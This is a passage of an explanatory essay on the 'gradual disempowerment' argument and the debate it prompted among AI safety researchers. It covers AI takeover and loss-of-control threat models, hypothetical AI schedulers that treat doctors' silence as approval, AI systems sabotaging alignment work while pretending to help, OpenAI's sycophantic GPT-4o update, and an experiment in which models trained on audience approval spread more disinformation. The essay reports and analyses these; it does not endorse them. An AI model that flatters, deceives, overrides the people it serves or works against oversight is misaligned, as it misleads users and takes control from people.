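People remember, repeat and act on only a small share of the ideas they come up with. Those ideas become common, whether or not they are good for anyone, and the rest disappear. But ideas have so far needed people to hold and spread them, which has limited how harmful they could be. A belief that ruined its believers left fewer people to pass it on, and a society that such beliefs made poor or weak tended to lose ground to its neighbors.

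One of the paper's authors later illustrated this in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain because of a prophecy that the dead would rise and drive out the British. Tens of thousands starved. Hardly anyone believes the prophecy today, partly because it was so destructive to the people who believed it.

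AI could weaken this limit. AI systems can already write stories and arguments, choose which ones people see, and learn from one another's output. If machines do most of the work of creating, selecting and passing on ideas, an idea can spread widely even while the people who believe it do badly. Culture would also change faster, because a custom that takes a generation to pass from parents to children might pass between machines in an afternoon. Many new versions could then appear before anyone had seen the effects of the first.

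Machines might not have to take over much of the work. Suppose each carrier of an idea wins one new carrier every five years. People who hold a harmless idea pass it on for 20 years, so each wins four new carriers and the idea spreads. People who hold a ruinous idea can pass it on for only two years, so each wins 0.4 new carriers on average and the idea dies out. Now suppose that some carriers are machines, which keep going for 20 years whatever the idea does to people. If h is the share of carriers who are human, the average carrier of the ruinous idea wins

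0.2 × [2h + 20(1 − h)]

new carriers. The idea starts to spread when this number passes 1, which happens once machines make up more than a sixth of the carriers.

In this model, however, the ruinous idea never does better than the harmless one. Even if every carrier were a machine, each idea would gain four new carriers. A reader of *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* raised the same problem, asking why a culture that didn't need human brains would become hostile to people rather than indifferent. It would become hostile only if harming people helped an idea spread. For example, the belief that farmland should make way for data centers could lead to more machines, which could then spread the belief. Another reader asked for concrete examples of how things might go badly, and complained that writing on gradual disempowerment often lacked them.

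The old limit was also fairly loose. The need for human carriers works against ideas that destroy their carriers, but many ideas that only make people miserable can still spread. For example, Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for hundreds of years. The practice crippled many women, but they could still raise daughters and bind their feet in turn.

### The Sydney example

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of behavior passing from one AI system to another. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine that sometimes called itself Sydney and behaved erratically. It told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. People posted their conversations online, the text ended up in the training data of later models, and some of those models could imitate Sydney.

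Sydney's case shows that one model's behavior can reach other models through the text they learn from, but little else. People did almost all of the spreading, by sharing the conversations they found funny or alarming, writing news stories about them, and gathering the text. Microsoft restricted the chatbot within days, so its later fame owed much more to human curiosity than to any advantage among machines. A model that can imitate Sydney also hasn't necessarily adopted its outlook. Better evidence of culture among AI systems would be a habit that spread from one system to another because it was easy to copy, without any person choosing it. Researchers ran experiments on such culture only later.

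### How this differs from manipulation

Christiano and Critch had also worried about what people would come to believe. In *What failure looks like*, convincing stories eventually hide the failure of laws from the public. News plays a bigger role in one of the fast versions in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where automated organizations that trade in a new digital currency set up anonymous news sites. At first the sites leak true information about companies to make them more willing to do business with the organizations. Later, almost everyone sees news selected to make the automated economy look good. The organizations also give many homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation, and some religious leaders call the new wealth a miracle.

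In these stories, an AI system manipulates people because that helps it reach a goal, such as higher profits or less regulation. With better goals, it would have no reason to. The 2025 argument doesn't require a manipulator. In a hypothetical example, hospitals use AI schedulers that share tips with one another. One tip is to treat a request as approved if the doctor hasn't replied within ten minutes. Other schedulers adopt it because it saves time, and within weeks it is normal practice in most hospitals. No scheduler has deceived anyone, but doctors have lost some control over their patients' care. Many doctors would have refused to adopt the practice, but it spread without needing them to.

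The loss of human carriers of culture differs from Christiano's and Critch's mechanisms because it could operate even if every AI system were honest. It also differs from the claim that institutions serve people because they need people, since under that claim a ruler or a company has something to gain from neglecting them.

In a 2008 talk, before any of these accounts, the psychologist Susan Blackmore argued that machines were beginning to copy, vary and select ideas on their own. She called such ideas "temes" and warned that machines carrying them could continue on a planet where humans could no longer live. The 2025 paper brought this argument into the debate about slow failure and combined it with parallel claims about companies and governments.

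### Who decides what people watch and read?

Tom Davidson, who had reviewed the principal-agent literature with Carlier in 2020, was skeptical of much of the paper but liked this part. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he called very rough, he agreed that culture had always had to keep people economically productive, and that its evolution would become more frightening without that limit.

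Davidson then objected that the paper dealt mainly with the supply of culture. Even if AI produces most of what people watch and read, people will decide what sells as long as they have most of the money. He also expected some harmful culture to correct itself, because people exploited by AI content would visibly do badly and lose status, while others would copy those who were flourishing. But he accepted that very anti-human cultures could evolve if people had already lost their wealth and legal protections.

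Kulveit replied in the comments that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but these come largely from culture, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, which he thought had influenced Elon Musk, even though Musk was more than ten million times richer. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produced culture, and that anyone who adopted an idea bad enough to stop them functioning would also lose influence. One of Kulveit's co-authors doubted that ownership would help much, because people already produce clickbait for money and companies would compete to produce more of it.

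Another commenter on Davidson's post compared AI to the writers of eighteenth-century France. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, even though he opposed much of what it stood for, because hardly anyone equally witty was defending it. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce, this advantage may disappear. Even if groups that favor people paid for only 1 percent of all content, they might make it about as entertaining as the rest, and readers could then choose the message they preferred. A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues similarly saw little reason to expect media to evolve toward disempowerment. AI could produce better-tailored content and artificial friends without leaving everyone completely fooled about the state of the world.

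Cigarettes suggest that Davidson's correction works, but slowly. In 1950, researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. About 42 percent of American adults still smoked in 1965, and the share took more than half a century to fall to around 12 percent. Smokers had money and could see what was happening to other smokers. If AI-made habits do their damage as slowly as cigarettes but new ones arrive every month, people may not learn to avoid them fast enough. Davidson's objection is also weaker for customs that pass only between machines, like the schedulers' ten-minute rule. Patients could choose a hospital with better customs, but only if they knew what each hospital's customs were.

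### When one institution has to repair another

People often use one institution to correct another, for instance when voters ask the state to regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues point out that influence passes between the economy, culture and the state whether or not it helps people. A company that profits from AI can lobby for looser rules and pay for media that present the old rules as backward. Looser rules then let it replace more workers, who have less money left for political campaigns. Davidson describes a similar path through culture, in which people who profit from companies' growing use of AI come to believe that AI deserves to succeed humanity, and more of them then accept the risk of losing control.

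Davidson asked why the three domains wouldn't keep one another healthy, since they start out fairly healthy. A co-author replied that they could easily make one another worse instead.

A short calculation shows why both are possible. Suppose each point of economic influence that people lose costs them g points of political influence, and each point of political influence they lose costs them g points of economic influence. An initial economic loss of 1 point then grows to

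1 + g² + g⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − g²).

If g is 0.5, the total loss is about 1.3 points, and if g is 0.9, it is about 5.3. If g is 1 or more, the losses never stop growing. The same formula applies to gains, so one point of influence won back by a reform would grow by the same factor. Links between institutions only make a loss or a recovery larger, so they can't explain why people lose influence in the first place. Nobody has measured how much larger they make it.

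The paper adds that recoveries might be hard because using one institution to repair another increases reliance on the one doing the repair. The clearest case is redistribution. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen enough to live on. This solves the immediate economic problem but makes citizens more dependent on the state. If someone has $30,000 in wages and $10,000 in government benefits, halving benefits takes an eighth of their income. If the whole $40,000 comes from the state, the same decision takes half.

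The state also depends less on these citizens than it did, because its money comes from the companies. Citizens have to rely on votes, protests and public debate to keep it honest, which makes culture more important. If AI systems produce most of the news and commentary, people have to keep those systems honest too.

To make people less dependent on the state, Davidson suggested that it give everyone a sum of money from taxes on AI, require them to invest the money, and let them spend only the returns. They would then have a permanent income without needing a new decision in their favor each year. Kulveit noted that they would still depend on the state to protect their property. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today, when people already depend on the state for that protection. A co-author answered that a worker who loses all her savings can still earn a living, while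 a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

Alaska shows that such payments can be vulnerable even when people still have jobs. The state pays each resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut a year later. Alaskans then elected a governor who promised full payments, but legislators did not restore the old formula. The fund survived because politicians found it easier to reduce a payment than to confiscate an asset, which supports Davidson's plan. The governor would have had a harder time taking the money if residents had owned the shares directly.

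Mutual reinforcement is mostly a new combination of old mechanisms. Christiano described companies capturing their regulators, Critch described countries loosening their rules to attract business, and Kasirzadeh in 2024 described harms across the economy, politics and the military that made one another worse. Reinforcement isn't a separate cause, because it would have no failure to spread if the economy, culture and the state were each still serving people well. The point about shifting the burden adds more. Christiano had described a related problem in 2019: people who replace a bad measure need another measure to judge the replacement. Kulveit and colleagues applied similar reasoning to whole institutions and gave a reason why the obvious remedy of paying people who lose their jobs might leave them less secure than their incomes suggested.

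### Would people fight back?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticized this picture in *Why do we need social singularity?* in August 2026. As with Kasirzadeh's scenario, he objects that the feedback only ever makes the danger worse and that people hardly organize against it. He thinks this treats technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers.

Jedlička expects conflict instead. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may organize against it even if bad management was the real cause, just as depositors who believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He imagines a struggle between people whose living depends on AI companies and people whom AI has pushed out of work or power. This struggle might redirect AI development before very advanced AI exists, a turning point he calls a "social singularity". If many people believe a forecast of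 disempowerment, their resistance could therefore keep it from coming true. He also doubts that people would lose influence everywhere at once, because the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing their disempowerment would not be enough for people to stop it, because they would need money, votes or public debate to act, and they would be losing influence over all three at once. Cultural change might also lead many of them to see handing over control as progress. If they revolted anyway, AI-equipped security forces could stop them.

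Jedlička's examples fit this answer better than he suggests. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and the machines spread. Farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s did somewhat better, since many farmers were slow to bring the machines back. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI. But the studios still needed writers, so the strike shows what people can achieve before they lose their leverage.

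People who waited for wages to fall before they organized would therefore have a real chance to act, but perhaps not for long. In Korinek and Suh's wage example, workers still earn 43 percent of output when wages have fallen by about a third from their peak. People would notice that fall, and a general strike would still be powerful. Once machines take over another 3 percent of tasks, the workers' share drops to 14 percent.

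A gradual loss of power can also involve conflict. In his exchange with Davidson, Kulveit mentioned the British monarch, in whose name officials still do many things that the monarch has no real say in. Another commenter objected that kings had not lost their power quietly. Charles I was executed after going to war with Parliament, and James II was deposed. Both points are right, since the monarchy's power declined over several centuries, with civil war and revolution along the way.

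Jedlička concedes much of this. He writes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, that nobody can reliably predict such upheavals, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. His critique gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or uniform, but much less reason to think that people would win.

The accounts of 2019 and 2021 include more resistance than the 2025 paper does, but in each case it fails.

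| Account | Who resists | Why they fail |
|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | Populist movements, and states that slow down | The movements push in the wrong direction, and the states fall behind |
| Critch's production web | Worried citizens and strict regulators | A shutdown would mean civil war, and strict countries lose business |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Regulators, diplomats and watchdogs | Their repairs work until nobody can understand them |
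| Kulveit and colleagues | Voters, strikers and protesters | They have lost their leverage, and AI can suppress a revolt |

Christiano's second story contains the clearest example of the corrective feedback that Jedlička finds missing. Drones begin to steal, kidnap and extort, and cities need automated defenses against them. Governments then adopt rules and surveillance that allow each attack to be traced to someone responsible. AI systems learn to avoid actions that would bring a penalty, and the attacks stop being a serious problem. States also sign treaties that seem to work, but people still lose control.

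Jedlička's objection that gradual scenarios leave out resistance applies less to the older accounts than to the 2025 paper. A related objection applies to all of them: they give too little argument for who would win. Christiano gives the populist movements of 2019 a single sentence, and Critch doesn't explain why governments facing human extinction would consider a civil war the worse option. The 2025 paper describes less resistance but gives a better reason to expect it to fail, since people have less leverage once their work and taxes no longer matter. That reason applies only after AI has replaced most workers, and the paper contains little about the earlier years, when people could still fight back.

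## 2025–2026: whether the argument works if AI systems are aligned

Kulveit and colleagues write that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. They think society could drift away from what people want even if every system follows its instructions. This is the paper's boldest claim to novelty. Christiano presented his 2019 story as a failure of alignment, and Critch's production web turned out to depend on flawed objectives as well as competition, so neither had shown how people could lose control of AI systems that served them well.

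### Would owners ask their AI what was coming?

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, made the main objection online soon after the paper appeared. He assumed for the sake of argument that researchers had solved single-single alignment and that the alignment tax, the extra cost or loss of performance from using an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, was small. He argued that shareholders, board members and officials could then ask their AI systems where different ways of running a company or a government would lead. If one would leave everyone powerless, they would choose another.

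Critch's critics had made much the same argument in 2021. Greenblatt stressed that owners wouldn't have to cooperate with one another. A shareholder who wants to stay rich will vote against a plan that makes the shares worthless, whatever other companies do. Organizations could even hand nearly all their decisions to AI, as long as people still chose how to spend the profits.

Greenblatt claimed only that some humans would remain in control. He still worried that some people would use AI to grab power, and he thought it fairly plausible that conflict during the transition would kill more than half of humanity.

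One commenter doubted that companies could afford to keep human workers. Suppose company A pays one human $5,000 a month and spends $5,000 on five AI workers, while company B spends $10,000 on ten AI workers. If each worker produces the same amount, B gets the output of ten workers for the price of A's six, and investors will prefer B. Greenblatt agreed that everyone might soon be out of work. But B still has human owners, and he estimated that feeding all of humanity would cost about 1 percent of world output, a share that would shrink as the economy grew. The commenter replied that living as comfortably as people do today costs far more than food. It does, but that cost would also shrink as a share of output.

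Duvenaud called Greenblatt's objection obvious, said the paper had not directly addressed it, and agreed that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough. The paper itself lists AI delegates that would argue for people's interests among its possible remedies, but the authors gave several reasons to doubt that such delegates would save people.

### AI that serves an institution

Kulveit's reason was that companies and states, rather than individuals, develop and use most AI, so the systems will serve those institutions. He thought Greenblatt overestimated how much control leaders have even now. In his view, a chief executive or prime minister largely serves the institution in return for money and status. He also asked who would be seeking the advice. He imagined an honest AI telling a citizen that the country was on a path to disempowerment and needed massive reform, but that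 it couldn't legally help destabilize the government and could offer mental health tips instead.

In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit presented this as a dilemma. If the US government's AI systems serve the state in general, no human has real power over them, and officials merely approve what the systems do. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship.

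Democracies already have a partial answer to this dilemma. American soldiers obey the president only within laws that Congress can change, and AI systems could follow the same rule. Davidson asked why officials who saw they were losing power wouldn't change the systems' goals. Kulveit's argument therefore works only if nobody can change those goals.

Duvenaud described how that might happen. A government starts using an AI system slightly more capable than any human. Some people want its written principles to favor world peace and others want them to favor the country's own interests, so the principles become a muddle of both. Factions then compete to edit them, and the system ends up devoted to the growth of one power structure, with everyone else permanently marginalized. Greenblatt agreed that aligning AI to a target so far from humanity's interests could be an existential problem.

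The two sides were therefore partly discussing different kinds of alignment. Critch and Krueger's 2020 definition of single-single alignment covers AI systems that serve either a person or an organization. A system that faithfully serves a person will warn that person about a loss of power, but one that faithfully serves an organization might have no reason to.

The difference is small for an ordinary company, which exists to enrich particular people. But some wealth has no individual owners. Harvard's endowment, for example, is worth more than $50 billion and has trustees but no shareholders. If the trustees told an AI manager only to make the fund grow forever, the AI could obey perfectly without benefiting anyone. For humanity as a whole to lose power this way, such institutions would have to outgrow those with human owners, and their trustees would have to be unable or unwilling to change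 the instructions.

Kulveit gives the example of the British monarch. Monarchs lost their say over what officials do in their name, but the power went to Parliament and its ministers, who are also human, so the example doesn't show humans as a whole losing power.

### What it costs to avoid a race

Duvenaud worried mainly about competition. People might be fine if they can easily agree not to race one another, but if agreement is difficult, they could be disempowered even if they foresee it.

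*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) formally models such a trap. A company that replaces its workers keeps all the savings, but those workers buy less from every company. Suppose an industry has ten companies, and each one that automates saves 10 but costs the industry 20 in lost sales, or 2 per company. Automating earns each company 8 more than holding back, whatever the others do. But when all ten automate, each saves 10 and loses 20. A monopolist would bear the whole loss from automating and so would hold back. The model therefore predicts the worst results in industries with many small competitors.

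An honest AI adviser would tell each owner to automate, because that is the best choice for an owner acting alone. Good advice doesn't solve the problem, and neither does a voluntary agreement, since every company gains by breaking it. A law could solve it, and the problem also disappears if the government fully replaces the lost wages. The model has one sector and one period, and it concerns lost profits and jobs. The owners end up poorer than they could have been but still own their companies.

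Countries have no government above them to pass such a law. Duvenaud imagined several states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a settlement or compete to make threats they couldn't take back. A weaker state might refuse any complicated deal for fear of losing power in the end. Duvenaud was unsure what would happen, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

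Davidson expected coordination to get easier. Only a few countries and companies would lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people would have to agree. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which rewards cooperation, and they could learn from truthful AI that they were heading for disaster. He couldn't see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would all end up powerless. In the worst case, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then come out and take control of whatever those systems had won.

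A co-author answered that even people who want to cooperate may not agree on how to divide the gains. Leaders might also accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI takes over. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the rest, who need power now to have any later.

Davidson also raised verification as a problem for his own argument. Before one country's AI can trust another's, it may have to inspect that system's code and training data. The second country will refuse if it fears that the inspecting AI will pass its secrets home, and it can't rule this out without inspecting that AI in turn. This is a good reason to expect some agreements to fail, though it would presumably matter less to leaders who thought they were about to lose everything.

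### A one-time or a perpetual tax

Krueger thought that people who made sacrifices for safety would lose to people who didn't. He described two teams of humans and AI systems. Each week, team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B tells its AI to do the same while making sure that B's humans stay in charge. Whichever team is more powerful at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicted that team A would survive, but that its humans would no longer be in power.

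Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive. He also thought B's handicap would be tiny if alignment was solved, because B's AI could pursue power exactly as A's did, use a few resources to keep its humans alive, and let them decide later how to use the power it had gained. He thought their main disagreement was that Krueger expected a perpetual alignment tax, whereas he expected a one-time tax to be enough.

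Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the reckless one grows by 30 percent a year. The careful one either loses 10 percent of its resources once and then grows at the same rate, or loses nothing at the start but grows by only 27 percent a year.

| Years | Careful company's share of the total, one-time tax | Careful company's share of the total, perpetual tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 50% |
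| 10 | 47% | 44% |
| 50 | 47% | 24% |
| 100 | 47% | 9% |

The perpetual tax does less damage for the first four years but eventually takes almost everything. The careful company still keeps growing, so its owners suffer relative rather than absolute disempowerment, unless the reckless company uses its advantage against them.

Krueger thought the tax would recur because people would have to keep checking new systems. Even a perfectly aligned AI is a gamble for an owner who has no strong evidence that it is aligned, and owners who skip the expensive checks will move faster. The boards in Critch's 2021 example gave up their meetings for much the same reason. Krueger imagined an honest AI offering to build a successor that would probably win the competition but had only a 90 percent chance of being aligned. If an owner accepts seven such offers, the chance that every successor is aligned falls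 to about 48 percent.

Greenblatt estimated how much a one-time delay would reduce a company's chance of winning a race that only one company could win. Suppose a careful company is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If alignment is already solved, it has almost an even chance of winning. If not, it might pause for a month to work on the problem, with a 50 percent chance of success. It would then win only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 1/3, so its chance of winning with aligned AI is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. That is a large reduction, but Greenblatt pointed out that the danger in this case comes from AI that nobody has aligned.

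The same is true of Krueger's version. It gives a good reason to think that inventing alignment methods won't be enough, because competition may stop people from using them. But it doesn't show that people would lose power to AI systems that really were aligned.

### Obedient advisers and unwise users

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, was torn about Greenblatt's argument. He agreed that people who dislike where things are heading can ask an AI what to do about it. But he suggested a "law of conservation of wisdom", which says that an AI that follows its users' wishes won't supply wisdom they lack. Someone may want a good future and also want never to question a cherished belief. If that belief leads to ruin, the AI may still have followed the person's wishes as well as possible, because it couldn't satisfy both. A bad outcome therefore doesn't prove that the AI was misaligned.

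Developers could train AI to give more weight to what people would want after careful thought. Byrnes saw three problems with this. The developers and customers who choose what to build and buy are the same people who lack wisdom. Teaching an AI what people would want on reflection raises difficult philosophical questions. And an AI that makes its users wiser is changing them on purpose, so they have less control over it.

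Wei Dai had raised a similar objection in 2019, that an aligned AI would respect its users' mistakes. One reply to Byrnes was that people who ignore good advice lose influence to people who take it, so humanity as a whole keeps some control over the future. If only 1 percent of people listened, that control might fall a hundredfold, but it wouldn't vanish. Byrnes answered that some problems require nearly everyone to act sensibly. A race would continue, for example, if half the decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate an end to it and the other half thought the idea was stupid.

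Users may also stop checking the advice. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), an AI system that can only talk gains control as fast as its user stops second-guessing it, and its answers affect how fast that happens. A developer might test an AI investment adviser before release and find that no single answer could do much harm, because clients check everything. After a year of good answers, the clients may have stopped checking. This is harmless if the adviser is fully aligned, but Greenblatt's safeguard then depends on the AI being aligned well enough to deserve the trust people will eventually give it.

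### Who receives the income?

Davidson had a simpler objection to the economic part of the paper. Income that no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of capital, who are also human, so humanity's share doesn't have to fall.

Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to owners of capital. The ten richest of its hundred people own 90 percent of the capital and earn 30 percent of the wages. The table shows how total income and the income of the other ninety people change when AI takes over all the work.

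| Situation | All people | The ninety |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 100 | 46 |
| AI does the work and people own it | 100 | 10 |
| AI does the work and keeps the 60 in wages | 40 | 4 |
| The same, with half of AI wages taxed and shared equally | 70 | 31 |
| People own the AI, but it spends 30 on things they don't want | 70 | 7 |

In the second row, most people have lost nearly four-fifths of their income, although humanity as a whole has lost none. If the economy grew more than 4.6-fold, the ninety would be richer than before, but they would still have far less influence than the ten, so this is concentration of power, as Davidson concluded.

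Two formal models from February 2025 illustrate the point in opposite ways. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) predicts a complete collapse of human economic power, but it defines that power as people's share of labor income. That share falls to zero once AI does all the work, even if people own every machine. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that AI labor is divided among households according to their wealth when the technology arrives. A parameter sets how much wealth matters, ranging from an equal division to one in which the richest households get nearly everything. At every setting, people as a group receive all of the AI labor.

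Humanity's total share can fall only if AI systems own something, as in the third and fourth rows, or spend their owners' money on the wrong things, as in the last. Davidson saw no reason why competition would lead to AI systems owning things, since a person can compete by letting an AI make as much money as possible without supervision and still own the proceeds. If AI systems did earn wages, they might compete with one another until their pay barely covered the cost of the computers they ran on, leaving them nothing to save. A co-author replied that companies face competition too, yet some earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain lasting advantages.

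People might still choose to let AI own things. One of the paper's authors, replying to a different critic, expected the limits on AI rights to be the first protection to fail. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses corporations that AI systems would run and humans would own. It suggests that the owner of a successful one might let the AI use some of the corporation's assets for the AI's own goals, as a kind of salary. But an AI whose only goals were its owner's would have no use for a salary. This route to AI ownership therefore starts with systems that have goals of their own, which already involves some misalignment.

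Kulveit and colleagues also doubted that people could hold on to their capital. They cited Beren Millidge, who pointed out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. A co-author told Davidson that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with good advice. Another commenter replied that this restricts AI systems at least as much as people. Both examples show how one group of humans can lose its wealth to another, which is a reason to expect concentration of power.

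Such concentration could be catastrophic even if no AI disobeyed. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a fully aligned system will pursue terrible outcomes if the people it serves want them, and that a few people who controlled such systems could take control of everyone else.

### AI that is almost aligned

Davidson thought the most distinctive version of gradual disempowerment lay between success and failure at alignment. The AI systems don't seek power, but they persistently serve people a little badly. He compared this to the "going out with a whimper" scenario in the first part of Christiano's 2019 post, but with perhaps somewhat better alignment.

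He doubted that this middle state would last. Companies could have millions of AI systems, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as humans, work on alignment for all the years that disempowerment would take. If those systems were fairly well aligned, they would make progress and build better-aligned successors. If they were badly aligned, they might sabotage the work while pretending to help, and the threat would again be takeover. He also allowed that the systems might neither sabotage the research nor care whether it succeeds, and produce whatever earns a good score. People would then be optimizing a proxy for alignment research, the same kind of problem that Christiano had described earlier.

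In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson also tried to write the most convincing story he could of gradual disempowerment happening. In it, about twenty companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Users prefer systems that flatter them, and companies stop offering honest ones because honest AI makes the companies look bad. People come to believe that it's fine for AI to spend resources on its own projects, even worthless ones. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that keep more than 99 percent of what they produce for their own purposes. Because nobody dies, leaders have only a weak selfish reason to stop this.

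Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Radical cultural change often happens as older generations die, and he didn't expect these people to die off. A co-author replied that old people usually lose their influence long before they die. Davidson also considered a version of the story in which alignment is solved, so companies could make AI truthful but choose not to. He doubted that whole companies would deceive themselves this way, since their employees would have strong reasons to want the truth.

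His last objection was that a slow danger leaves time to respond, because people will understand it better once it begins and will have better AI to help them. But slow progress in AI can still change the economy suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a formal model of how companies combine people and machines. In the model, AI progress can reduce the human share of each company smoothly, but if companies are already either all human or all machine, a small improvement in AI can abruptly eliminate the human ones. In another case, the wages of human coordinators rise at first, because companies are getting larger, and fall only later, so wages may give as little warning as in Korinek and Suh's model.

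### What survives without misalignment

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) outlines eight ways humanity could lose all meaningful influence over civilization even if people could still switch AI off. Four people who co-wrote the 2025 paper mentored the project, so it isn't independent support, but the list helps separate what is new from what is old.

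Most of the paths have clear precedents. Misaligned AI could take over, or power could end up with particular people. People could come to depend on AI too much to shut it down, as Clarke described in 2020. Organizations that keep a human veto might be unable to compete, or people might never become good enough at coordinating; Critch described both problems in 2021. People might also hand over power voluntarily, as Critch suggested in 2024. The remaining paths are AI-driven cultural change, which Kulveit and colleagues had already described, and legal lock-in, which had no close counterpart in Christiano's or Critch's posts.

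People can hand over decisions without always losing influence. Davidson argued that aligned AI might make better decisions than people and increase people's effective control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. By GideonF's definition, people haven't been disempowered if they let AI run everything but can still change its course.

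Aligning individual AI systems isn't enough to prevent disempowerment. The best argument for this is that rulers and owners with perfectly obedient AI could neglect everyone they no longer need, a mechanism distinct from Christiano's and from the production web. But this would leave power with a few people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues emphasize humanity as a whole losing it. Krueger's race and Davidson's almost-aligned AI could disempower everyone, but only because people end up relying on misaligned systems.

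In two versions of the argument, all humans could lose power even if AI is aligned. In one, AI faithfully serves institutions that nobody can redirect. In the other, people knowingly give their power away. Both are coherent, but nobody has shown in detail how either would overcome resistance from the last people who still had power. Davidson guessed that such outcomes were about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

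The loss of leverage also makes misalignment more dangerous. One commenter on Davidson's post said that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic while the economy still needed people. A co-author agreed, and added that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. An AI system with slightly wrong goals would have less reason for such restraint if it could run the economy alone.

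## 2025–2026: evidence that earlier authors did not have

Kulveit and colleagues offered little evidence about AI itself, though more than Christiano and Critch had. They relied on long-run figures for wages and consumer spending, the history of how states came to serve their citizens, and the story of Microsoft's chatbot Sydney. This evidence can show that institutions have depended on people, but not that AI is ending this dependence or that anyone is worse off as a result.

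Much more evidence is now available, including experiments, payroll studies and companies' own reports of how they use AI. Most of it supports Christiano's 2019 account better than the 2025 account by Kulveit and colleagues.

### Optimizing for users' approval

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

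OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with the update. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as correctness and safety. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

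OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but this was only an impression, and OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released the update. It began withdrawing the update on April 28 and later called the release the wrong decision.

OpenAI's sycophancy problem is a clear real example of the first part of Christiano's story. The company optimized a proxy, which improved while the thing it stood for got worse, and managers trusted the measurements over people's judgment. The repair also fits, because Christiano expected people to notice and fix such failures at first. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, a second measure to correct the first, and to let testers' doubts block a release even when the numbers look good.

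It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the episode, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, each of which had looked beneficial separately, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The episode lasted less than a week, so it doesn't show that such failures become permanent. It was also easy to spot, and a model that flattered people only slightly more after each update might have stayed in use much longer.

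### Training models to win customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the same problem in a controlled experiment. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote competing messages, and an audience of 20 fictional people, simulated by a third model, chose its favorite. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

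After training, another AI model checked new messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of messages with each kind before and after the training version that used comments.

| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
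| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. In another case, a model changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

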